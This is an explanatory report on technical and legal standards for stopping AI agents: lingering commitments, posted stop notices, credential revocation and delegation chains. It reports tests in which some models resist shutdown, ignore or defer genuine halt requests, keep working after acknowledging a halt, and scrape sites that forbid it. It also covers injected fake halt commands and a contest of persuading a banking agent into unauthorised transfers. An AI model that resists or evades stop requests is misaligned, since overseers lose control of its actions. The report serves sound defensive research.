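# Standards for Shutting Down AI Agents and Denying Them Access

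## What is left when an AI agent is shut off

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing its own next steps and carrying them out with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. Agents now write and debug code, work alone for hours, manage calendars and shop for goods, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the February 2026 notice in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme of standards for them. Somebody will eventually need to stop an agent, perhaps because it has misread its instructions, an attacker has taken control of it, or the owner of a website does not want it there.

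Ending an agent's program is usually easy, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The agent may have placed orders that other companies' computers will carry out later, accepted offers, paid bills and sent documents to outsiders. A technical standard for shutdown would have to specify what a stop must achieve in each of these cases and how to check the result. No standard can settle who owes what to whom, because that is a matter for law.

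### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot send an email or pay a bill. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers often call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its state and resumes work.

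When an agent buys something, the model writes a text request for the purchase. The harness reads the request, contacts the shop and passes the shop's answer back to the model as new text. Switching off the model therefore stops new requests, but the shop still processes any order the harness has already sent.

*Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Anyone who wants to stop an agent must also consider its credentials and its sub-agents. A credential is what a receiving system accepts as proof that a request is authorised. A common form is the access token, a string of characters that works for a set time. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that the agency's questions about agent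 security cannot be adequately answered without addressing how agents obtain and use credentials and how their actions can be traced to a responsible party. Sub-agents are involved when an agent delegates part of its task, and some of its authority, to another agent or service. The second agent may run on another company's machines with its own model, harness and credentials.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a counterparty is anyone it deals with on the principal's behalf. The counterparty often sees only an order or a message that arrives with a valid credential, and none of the parts just listed.

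### Why ending the process does not end the work

CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, compares a model to a brain without a body and an agent to a worker who uses that brain. The comparison also helps explain what remains after shutdown. If a firm sends a worker home at two o'clock, the letters he posted are still on their way, and the colleague he asked for a favour that morning is still working on it. Similarly, an agent's messages can still arrive, and tasks it gave to others can continue, after it is shut off.

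A process is one running program on one machine. When it ends, the harness on that machine sends nothing more, but the records the agent has left elsewhere remain unchanged. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve an agent's authority or pass it on, including child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations, retry records, and operations that a provider has begun. The paper gives a hypothetical case in which an agent appears to have stopped cleanly. The agent has put a message into a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controller requests cancellation and receives a positive reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees the local process exit. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation request, so a worker program on another machine can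 still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

All three signs are accurate, but none gives the controller all the information it needs. The exit of a process shows only that the process has stopped on one machine. Revocation, the withdrawal of a previously valid credential, disables a particular token, but the agent may have already used that token to obtain another, or the provider may have checked it when preparing the operation and not need it again to complete the work. A positive reply to a cancellation request means only that the other system has accepted the request or tried to act on it. Zhu and Wang note that two agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, both treat cancellation as cooperative. They do not consider this a defect. Remote work may already have passed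 a point of no return when the request arrives, so a protocol cannot guarantee that cancellation will stop it.

Stopping an agent can depend on the cooperation of its running code, as a small experiment in *Nexus* (2026) shows. The paper describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices. The test task had twelve stages, and at each it waited 200 milliseconds and wrote a record. The stop request came after the third record. In twelve runs the task checked its cancellation status before every write, and it stopped at stage three every time. In another twelve runs it never checked, and it completed all its stages. The experiment used local writes in a test database, so it does not show how often real agents' tools make this check. The stop takes effect only when the running code reaches a point at which it checks. The mechanism does not forcibly interrupt arbitrary code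 or a request already on its way to a model.

Practitioners have run into the same difficulty in incident response. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, which more than 400 people attended, found that cutting off a single machine may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the agency's report on the workshop.

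### Four kinds of act

What an agent leaves behind falls into four kinds, depending on how far its action has progressed in the outside world.

*Future actions* are actions the agent, or anything working on its authority, would still take, such as a new search, a new order or a further message. Nobody outside has received anything from them yet.

A *pending commitment* is an act that the agent has begun or promised but not finished, such as a queued order, a reservation or an accepted offer that still awaits performance. An accepted offer can matter more than a queued order because it has reached a counterparty, who may have begun to rely on it, while the order may exist only inside the principal's own systems.

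A *completed transaction*, such as a settled payment or a deleted file, has already taken effect in another system. A later action may offset it, which is called compensation. For example, a refund returns the money, but the original payment remains in both parties' records.

An *irreversible disclosure* is the release of information to someone who cannot be made to forget it. Deleting the message does not undo the disclosure, because the recipient may still know what it contained.

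An act can change from one kind to another during the shutdown. An email in an outbox is a future action, but a second later it may be an irreversible disclosure in the recipient's inbox. A message can also belong to two kinds at once, as when an agent accepts an offer and attaches a confidential file.

An agent can leave lasting effects without an attack or a fault. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent told to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another example, an agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The first agent has completed a transaction and the second may have disclosed information, and both stayed within their permissions. Revoking those permissions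 afterwards prevents a repeat but does not undo what the agents did. Zhu and Wang note the same limit in their own method, which concerns what can still happen after a cut-off. They write that irreversible effects from before the cut-off "remain historical facts".

### Two kinds of remedy

In an engineering remedy, a system prevents or reverses the act. For example, a payment service refuses an order from a withdrawn agent, or a database restores a deleted file from a copy. A legal remedy is a rule that sets who is bound by the act, who pays for it and who must be told about it. It applies to people and organisations, and it can work even when no machine can change anything.

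Respondents to NIST's request for comment asked mostly for engineering measures. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of the responses, lists a deterministic layer for enforcing policy, credentials of limited scope, and monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests. The enforcement layer consists of enforcement points, which are programs outside the agent's control that check each action and can block it. NIST had asked to what extent "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions are in use. It did not ask who bears the loss when no rollback exists, which is unsurprising for an agency that studies technology and does not adjudicate.

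National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) leaves open whether the user, the company that deployed the agent or the company that built its model is legally responsible when an agent makes a commitment, carries out a transaction or discloses information. These are the kinds of act that shutting down an agent does least to undo.

The two remedies depend on each other. To recover money, a firm needs a payment system that can return it and, if the payee objects, a rule that requires the payee to give it up. A duty to notify people whose data has leaked does little good if the firm kept no record of what its agent sent. Prevention also has legal effects, since a system that blocks the performance of a valid contract may put the principal in breach.

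### A purchasing agent stopped at 14:00

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses an agent to buy equipment and deal with suppliers, and shuts it off at 14:00 on a working day. The firm is the principal, and the suppliers and the recipient of the payment are counterparties.

| Time | State of affairs | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | The agent paid an invoice of $4,800. | Completed transaction |
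| 13:55 | The agent emailed a supplier a price list that names 300 customers. | Irreversible disclosure |
| Before 14:00 | The agent accepted a supplier's offer that carries a $6,000 cancellation fee. | Pending commitment |
| Before 14:00 | The agent delegated price searches to a second agent. | Future actions |
| 14:00 to 15:00 | The agent's access token is valid for 60 more minutes. | Future actions |
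| 15:00 | A $48,000 laptop order is due to leave the queue. | Pending commitment |

The token expires at the minute the order is scheduled. Whether that matters depends on whether the purchasing system checks the token again when it releases the order. The facts given don't establish whether it does, whether the second agent has its own credential, or why the firm stopped the first agent. The first agent may have had permission for every act in the table.

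### NIST and the force of its documents

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, so any force its documents have comes from elsewhere. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to IEEE's *NIST*.

The most formal of them are the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which the Secretary of Commerce approves. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, each FIPS has a section stating where it is mandatory, and federal agencies cannot waive a mandatory FIPS. The statute behind this rule, the Federal Information Security Management Act, also applies to private companies with government contracts. NIST develops a FIPS only where no acceptable industry standard exists. Its programme for agents aims for industry-led standards, so a FIPS on agent shutdown looks unlikely for now.

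The Special Publications are more likely vehicles. The SP 800 series contains guidelines and technical specifications on computer security, and the SP 1800 series contains practice guides. Interagency or Internal Reports record research findings. NIST explains in its general information on the SP 800 series that statutes, regulations or government policies may require or encourage federal agencies to follow a publication, and that others adopt it voluntarily unless a contract obliges them to. The word "shall" in such a publication marks what someone must do to implement the document correctly. Whether anyone has to implement it depends on other law, so a sentence such as "the operator shall revoke all delegated credentials" would not bind operators on its own.

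By November 2026 NIST had several such projects under way, including one on the identity and authorisation of agents and a set of voluntary incident practices that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* dates to 16 October. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also lists a planned revision of SP 800-61, the agency's core guidance on incident response, and further guidance on incidents with autonomous agents. These documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". An executive order of September 2026 prescribes the term for official use, and the term does not imply anything about how capable a system is.

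Voluntary guidance can bind private firms when a government or corporate buyer writes it into a contract. SP 800-171, which covers the protection of controlled government information in outside organisations' systems, works this way. If the purchasing firm in the example sold to a federal agency, a clause in that contract could require it to follow a NIST guideline on revoking credentials and make it liable for damages if it did not. Regulators can also give voluntary guidance force. The law firm Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks are not binding regulations but frequently influence what supervisors expect, especially in financial services. National Law Review cites the precedent of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document of January 2023 that appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months.

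The courts are the least certain channel. Claimants in a negligence suit must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and an article in National Law Review predicts that their lawyers will cite NIST guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires. This is plausible because courts need some measure of ordinary practice. However, the article names no case in which a court has judged an agent's operator by such guidance, and the use of this argument in shutdown cases is still only a prediction.

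## A posted notice that agents are asked to obey

The least demanding standard for shutting off agents would specify only a message and where to put it. A server's owner publishes a value such as "deny", and any agent that reads it should leave. This value is a policy flag, which has an effect only if an agent or a program reads it and obeys.

### The case for a notice

Anyone who runs a server can post a notice at almost no cost, without an account, a contract or a shared key linking the server to the company behind the agent. This is an advantage on the open web, where site owners cannot know in advance whose agents will visit.

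A notice can also be more selective than blocking access. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, points out that agents often log in with human credentials, so the server cannot tell the agent from the person. Blocking the account shuts out both, while a notice addressed to agents leaves the person's access alone. A notice can also give a reason, whereas an agent refused without one may assume there was an error and try again. The server can log who received the notice and when, which may later help the owner argue in court that the agent's operator had fair warning.

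### The precedent of robots.txt

Websites have posted such notices since 1994, when Martijn Koster devised robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of a site that crawlers should stay out of. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically, for instance for a search engine. In *RFC 9309*, the internet standard for the file, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A site that needs real protection should use a password or something similar.

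Each group of rules in the file names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the paths it may or may not visit. If a server error keeps crawlers from getting the file, they must assume that the whole site is off limits. They may keep a copy of the file for a day, so a new rule can take 24 hours to reach even a crawler that follows the standard. That delay is tolerable for a search engine but far too long for stopping an agent.

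Compliance has been uneven. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) scored individual bots from 0 to 1 on whether they obeyed a "disallow" rule. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, scored 1.000, while Applebot scored 0.043, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt.

A good score can also go out of date. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, OpenAI removed the promise of compliance for ChatGPT-User from its documentation in December 2025. OpenAI reasons that a person asked for the page, and nobody expects a person's browser to consult robots.txt. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) counters that an agent hands the page to software rather than to the user, which arguably makes the agent a crawler. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt even when a user has asked for the page, and xAI's documentation does not address the point. Search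 Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from TollBit, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

Agents that read a notice may still not follow it. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents scrape websites that forbid it, a GPT agent fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, yet complied in only 14.2% of cases. When agents explained why they had scraped a site that explicitly prohibited it, they usually said that robots.txt allowed it, and they disregarded the terms. A standard for notices would therefore need to specify what an agent does when two notices on one site conflict.

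### The Recuse Signal, line by line

Munirathinam proposes a notice written for agents, the Recuse Signal. It consists of one line in a fixed format, followed by an explanation in plain English. The "deny" directive greets an agent on entry, and the "halt" directive goes to an agent already at work. The two published examples contain these parts:

| Part of the line | "Deny" example | "Halt" example |
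|---|---|---|
| Name and version | RECUSE/0.1 | RECUSE/0.2 |
| Directive | deny | halt |
| reason | production (a live system, not a test copy) | operator-request |
| scope | all-automation | not used |
| ref | link to the owner's AI policy | link to the owner's AI policy |
| id | unique code for matching records | unique code for matching records |

Other available fields are "policy", "contact" and "expires". The listed reasons for a halt include a suspected compromise and an exceeded budget. An agent that cannot parse the line or does not recognise the directive must treat it as "deny".

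In response to "deny", a conforming agent must stop the operation and should report the notice and its id to its operator. "Halt" is stricter. The agent must issue no further commands, queries, tool calls or sub-tasks, and must not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue. It should take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it did and why it stopped. It should do this even if its own instructions imply that it should continue.

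An agent receives "deny" when it connects to a server, but it receives "halt" only with the server's next reply, for example at the end of a command's output. An agent that never contacts that server again therefore never receives "halt".

### Compliance at entry

Munirathinam tested the signal on a live server that agents reached over SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on a remote machine. The agents were asked to report how much disk space was free. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, had five runs in each condition, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had two. All of them withdrew when they saw "deny". Without the notice, the two OpenAI models completed the task every time.

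Munirathinam then added to the prompt a statement that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. GPT-4o's choice is arguably correct if the statement is true, but an attacker could write the same statement.

A larger round gave five models 20 runs each:

| Model | Withdrew after seeing "deny" |
|---|---|
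| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 |

Llama produced garbled output in most runs and registered the notice in only three. The other four models together withdrew in 82.5% of runs. Munirathinam also tried two milder directives, "throttle" (slow down) and "warn". No agent withdrew in the 176 runs where it saw one of these, so the models were responding to the specific directive, not just the word "Recuse". But "throttle" did not measurably slow them, and no agent passed a warning on to its operator.

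### Compliance in mid-task

In the halt test, the agents ran a server health check that took about four commands. They received the halt after the first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of their 40 combined runs, and issued about 2.5 further commands on average. They never mentioned the halt when it was in the command output, but acknowledged it in all 20 runs where it was in the conversation and finished the job anyway.

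Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o mini again in none. The paper concludes that notices are weaker in mid-task than at entry, but Gemini obeyed more often in mid-task (80% of the time) than at entry (55%). GPT-4o mini had a perfect record on "deny" at entry but never stopped in mid-task, which shows that good behaviour at entry does not predict good behaviour later, so a buyer who wants both would have to test for each.

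These are small samples from a single-author preprint, and the tasks only involved reading information. An agent that runs two more harmless commands may be finishing up rather than ignoring the halt, but for a purchasing agent, two more commands could be two more orders. Munirathinam also tested a program in the harness that ended the run as soon as the halt line appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while on the same task the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. This enforcement point works because it does not depend on the model's cooperation.

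### Stop requests from the agent's own operator

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025, revised 2026) reported that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with requests from the agent's own operator rather than from a server it was visiting. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions recorded by working developers). With ten interruption points and six kinds of request, the design came to 63,000 tests.

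The six requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production outage that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget. Each carried a digital signature. The agent could stop, defer, refuse, or ask to have the signature checked first.

| Collection | Stopped | Deferred, refused or kept working | Neither |
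|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 99.7% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 71.5%. DeepSeek's official non-compliance rate there is only 8.5%, because another 20% of its replies contained neither a valid stop nor any behaviour that counts as non-compliance. The stop rate in the first column is therefore the more useful figure for someone who needs an agent to stop.

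The stated reasons for not complying varied by collection. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. The most common reason on Terminal-Bench 2 was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), and on SWE-chat it was that the task came first (25.8%). Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

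On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the agent had confirmed the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In some of these, the agent may have selected the wrong option by mistake, since 18.5% of the annotated non-compliant replies on SWE-chat agreed in words to stop but selected "defer". The tests blocked the agents' commands and recorded only their replies, so a "stop" in these figures means that the agent agreed to stop, not that any process ended.

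### Stops from impostors

An agent that obeys every stop request will also obey a false one. A competitor could halt a firm's purchasing agent by adding a sentence to a product description. Biyani and colleagues tested each model 32 times by planting the emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task, and gave the agent no way to check it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 stopped 15 times and Fable 5 stopped once. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but it also disobeyed genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2 more often than any other model.

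The Recuse Signal has the same weakness. None of its listed fields is a signature. An unreadable signal counts as "deny", so even a garbled line should turn a conforming agent away. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could use the signal to manipulate agents, and therefore calls it a cooperative measure and not a security control.

The usual safeguard against forged requests is authentication. In *ShutdownMod*, the operator signs each request with a private key, and the agent already has a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the matching public key. The signature covers the text of the request, the task and the time of issue, so an attacker cannot alter a genuine stop request or reuse it on another task. A controller outside the agent checks the signature, so a file containing the word "verified" does not count as proof.

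Most models stopped more often when they could check a request's signature. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 stopped for 77.0% of unsigned requests and 93.9% of signed ones, and Kimi K3 went from 70.9% to 94.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped less often, dropping from 93.3% to 71.5%. Biyani and colleagues report no run in which the check failed, so the experiment does not show whether agents would ignore a forged signature. Checking was also optional. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in nearly all of its Terminal-Bench 2 runs, but it obtained a verdict in only 6.9% of runs, and the signature does not protect a model that stops without checking. A standard could avoid this by having the harness check every request before the model sees it.

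Requiring signatures makes a posted notice less practical for agents the website's owner doesn't know. A firm can give its own agent a key fingerprint in advance, but a website's owner cannot do so for every agent that might visit. A signature also proves only who sent the request, not that the sender has the authority to make it. For example, a shop may bar an agent from its own site, but that gives it no right to end the agent's work elsewhere.

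### What an obedient agent leaves behind

Suppose the firm's purchasing agent receives a genuine halt at 14:00 and obeys at once. It starts no new searches and places no new orders. The second agent keeps searching unless it receives a halt too, because Munirathinam's rules forbid the purchasing agent from creating new sub-tasks but do not require it to recall existing ones.

The $48,000 laptop order is already in a queue, and the halt does not remove it. The agent could try to cancel the order before it stops, but the rules allow it only the minimal step needed to reach a safe state, and Munirathinam does not define a safe state. If cancelling goes beyond that step, an obedient agent lets the order go out at 15:00. If cancelling is allowed, an agent that the firm may no longer trust decides which commitments to break, including whether to break the accepted offer, which has a $6,000 cancellation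 fee. A notice can stop a pending commitment only if the agent still has to take the next step.

The $4,800 payment and the emailed price list stay as they were. A "deny" at the supplier's login could have prevented that email only if the agent had encountered it before 13:55, while the list was still unsent.

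## Revoking the agent's identity and credentials

A firm that controls access to the systems its agent uses can shut the agent out without the agent's cooperation. Once the firm revokes the agent's credential, any service that checks for a valid one, such as the purchasing system, mail server or payment service, will reject the agent's requests. This works even if the model ignores an instruction to stop or never receives one.

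### The case for access control

With access control, a program outside the model decides whether to allow a request. Models vary in how reliably they obey a posted notice, but a program that checks requests against stored rules applies those rules the same way every time, no matter what the model has been persuaded to do. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security vendor Fortinet Federal: "You can't expect the model to protect itself." Fernandez has a commercial interest in this view, but Munirathinam's halt tests also support it.

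An administrator can withdraw one of an agent's permissions and leave the others. For example, a firm could take away a purchasing agent's right to pay but let it keep comparing prices. The service that receives the agent's requests can log each one it refuses in a place the agent cannot reach.

All this requires the agent to have its own credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials instead. Revoking a shared credential also locks out the person, and the logs may not show whether the person or the agent acted. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says in MeriTalk's report that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles".

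### NIST's concept paper and design tenets

NIST is developing this approach at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes applying existing identity standards to agents and names several candidates. OAuth 2.0 governs the tokens that give a program limited access to a service. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Next Generation Access Control represents permissions as a graph and can change them in response to events. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems.

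Booth and colleagues mostly ask for advice on revocation, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, excluding outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would do little to help a shop keep out a stranger's agent.

NIST used more than 600 responses to the concept paper in drafting ten principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) presented them on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable. Temporary access expires even if nobody has noticed a problem, and revocable access can be withdrawn early if somebody notices one.

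The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, so an administrator can change a misbehaving agent's permissions without changing its model. The tenets call for deterministic access decisions, and NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, one of the co-authors, said at a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts such work. The claim that access control builds on existing standards therefore holds for parts such as OAuth but is weaker for the combination that agents need. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still taking comments. The final product will be a practice guide in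 the SP 1800 series.

### How a token is issued, checked and revoked

In OAuth, an authorization server issues the tokens. The firm first registers its agent there and sets what the agent may do. When the agent starts work, its harness proves its identity to the server, for example with a secret key, and receives an access token with a set of permissions and an expiry time. It may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. The harness attaches the access token to every request it sends to a service.

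Many tokens are self-contained: they carry their permissions, their expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature, so the service can verify them by itself. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. Alternatively, the service can query the authorization server about whether the token is still active. Each query takes time, so services often store the answer and reuse it for a while.

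Revoking a token changes the authorization server's record but leaves the token itself unchanged. Services that query the server will then refuse the token, but those that check only its signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires.

Under RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation, the program that holds the token makes the revocation request. This works when an agent is signing off normally, but a firm that no longer trusts an agent needs an administrator's function in the authorization server to cut it off, and RFC 7009 does not define one. The firm must also revoke the refresh token. If it revokes only the access token, the refresh token may stay valid, and the agent can exchange it for a new access token.

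Short-lived tokens limit the damage when revocation fails or comes late. In *Back to the Future*, NIST warns that developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the quickest way to get them working, and that such keys end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so ending the agent's process does not stop a thief who has copied the token. NIST recommends credentials as short-lived as the agents that use them. It also points to proof-of-possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a copied token is useless without the key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) similarly proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on preventing attackers from obtaining tokens.

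A system can also signal a revocation to other services, using a message standardised by the OpenID Foundation to report that a session has ended. A service that receives the message can discard its stored approval and close the connection, but whether it does so depends on how its owner has set it up. The signal resembles a policy flag in that respect, but it is read by an ordinary program with a fixed rule, so the owner can test in advance whether the program will respond correctly.

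### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke and the moment when the last service starts refusing the agent. Where services check for revocation, its maximum length is:

exposure window = revocation delay + cache lifetime

The revocation delay is the time a revocation takes to reach the place where services check for it. The cache lifetime is how long a service reuses an earlier "valid" answer. In the worst case, a service stores that answer just before the revocation arrives, so the token keeps working for the revocation delay plus the cache lifetime, or until it expires, if that comes first. If services don't check for revocation, the token works until it expires.

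*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on withdrawing delegated authority, suggests a similar calculation, multiplying the window by the agent's rate of operations to get the maximum number it can still perform. At 14:00 the purchasing agent's token has 60 minutes left. At one call every two seconds, the agent could make up to 1,800 more calls if the services check only the token's signature and expiry. If the revocation reaches the services in 30 seconds and they don't cache earlier token checks, the maximum is 15 calls.

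| Arrangement | Longest window | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation check, 60 minutes of token life left | 3,600 seconds | 1,800 |
| No revocation check, 5 minutes of token life left | 300 seconds | 150 |
| Revocation check, 30-second delay, no cache | 30 seconds | 15 |
| Revocation check, 30-second delay, 5-minute cache, 60 minutes of token life left | 330 seconds | 165 |

A long cache can remove most of the benefit of revocation checks. With a five-minute cache, a revoked agent can keep its access slightly longer than it would with a five-minute token and no check.

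The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. Most of the 1,800 calls might be price searches, while 15 calls are enough to place 15 orders. A thief with a copied token may also make calls much faster than the agent did. A static API key with no expiry date keeps working until somebody disables it. The calculation leaves out work that a service accepted before the revocation, such as the queued laptop order, which may no longer need the token.

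### Checking every tool call

An agent with a valid token can use all the token's permissions, even for actions its principal would never approve. Pre-action authorization checks each tool call just before the harness carries it out. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a specification for this called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, capabilities and limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per payment.

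When the model requests a tool call, the harness pauses and sends the request to a policy engine. The engine first checks that the passport is active and lists the required capability. It then finds the policy for that capability, checks whether the agent's identity verification is thorough enough, and tests the request against rules such as the spending limit. If any step fails, or no policy exists, the engine denies the call. The harness blocks the call by default if it cannot reach the engine. The engine signs a record of every decision.

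Revocation depends on the first check. If an administrator suspends the purchasing agent's passport at 14:00, the engine will deny the agent's next call, even if its access token is valid for another hour. The suspension may take effect after a delay, because the engine caches passport lookups.

Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests to a cloud service, excluding the network trip. A local version took longer, 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate program. For an agent that makes one call every two seconds, 53 milliseconds adds less than 3% to the running time.

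The denial results come from a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The engine denied 2,419 of 4,437 requests. On the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts on the hardest level did.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the passport on the hardest level granted no capabilities and had a spending limit of $0, so the engine would have refused even a legitimate transfer. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. Still, an agent with an empty passport is much like one whose access the firm has revoked, and no participant got a transfer through by persuading the model. A deterministic check also enforces a bad policy reliably, and on the easiest level the engine denied only 5 of the 586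 requests that reached it.

The harness also has to call the engine, and an attacker who controls the harness can skip that call. A firm that suspects such an attack therefore needs the receiving services to refuse the agent as well. Version 1.0 of the specification has no rules for delegation, so it does not specify what happens to an agent's helpers when the firm suspends the agent's passport.

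### Revocation through delegation

The purchasing agent has delegated price searches to a second agent. Suppose that the firm also has a budgeting agent that uses the same search agent, and that the search agent gets delivery costs from a shipping agent at another company. The arrows show who has delegated authority to whom:

```
         ┌──> purchasing agent ──┐
firm ────┤                       ├──> search agent ──> shipping agent
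         └──> budgeting agent ───┘                     (other company)
```

The firm now withdraws its delegation to the purchasing agent. If it also revokes access for every agent below the purchasing agent, the search and shipping agents lose access even though both still have valid authority through the budgeting agent. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation, and it interrupts legitimate work.

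The search agent and the shipping agent get their authority only from the budgeting agent, so both should lose access when it does. But many revocation systems work only within one organisation. Revoking access only on the firm's own systems would stop the search agent but not the shipping agent. Leaving an agent with access it should have lost is called under-revocation.

VERA finds the exact set by comparing the graph before and after the cut:

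T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and the backslash means "without". The set reach(G) contains everyone whom a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, in this case the firm. In the graph above, all four agents are reachable before the withdrawal and all except the purchasing agent after it, so only the purchasing agent loses access. If the budgeting agent did not exist, three agents would be reachable before the withdrawal and none after it, so all three would lose access.

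A firm that withdraws several delegations at once has to compute their combined effect. Suppose it cuts both arrows that lead to the search agent. Neither cut alone removes any agent, because the other arrow remains. A system that handled the cuts separately and then combined the results would leave the search agent running. In random test graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled batches. The risk is greatest in an emergency, when a firm may withdraw many delegations at once.

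The other company also needs a way to check the result. In VERA, the organisation that grants a delegation signs it, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a list of the delegations it has accepted. An outsider can use these records and a signed list of all authorised agents to verify which agents have lost authority, without querying a central server.

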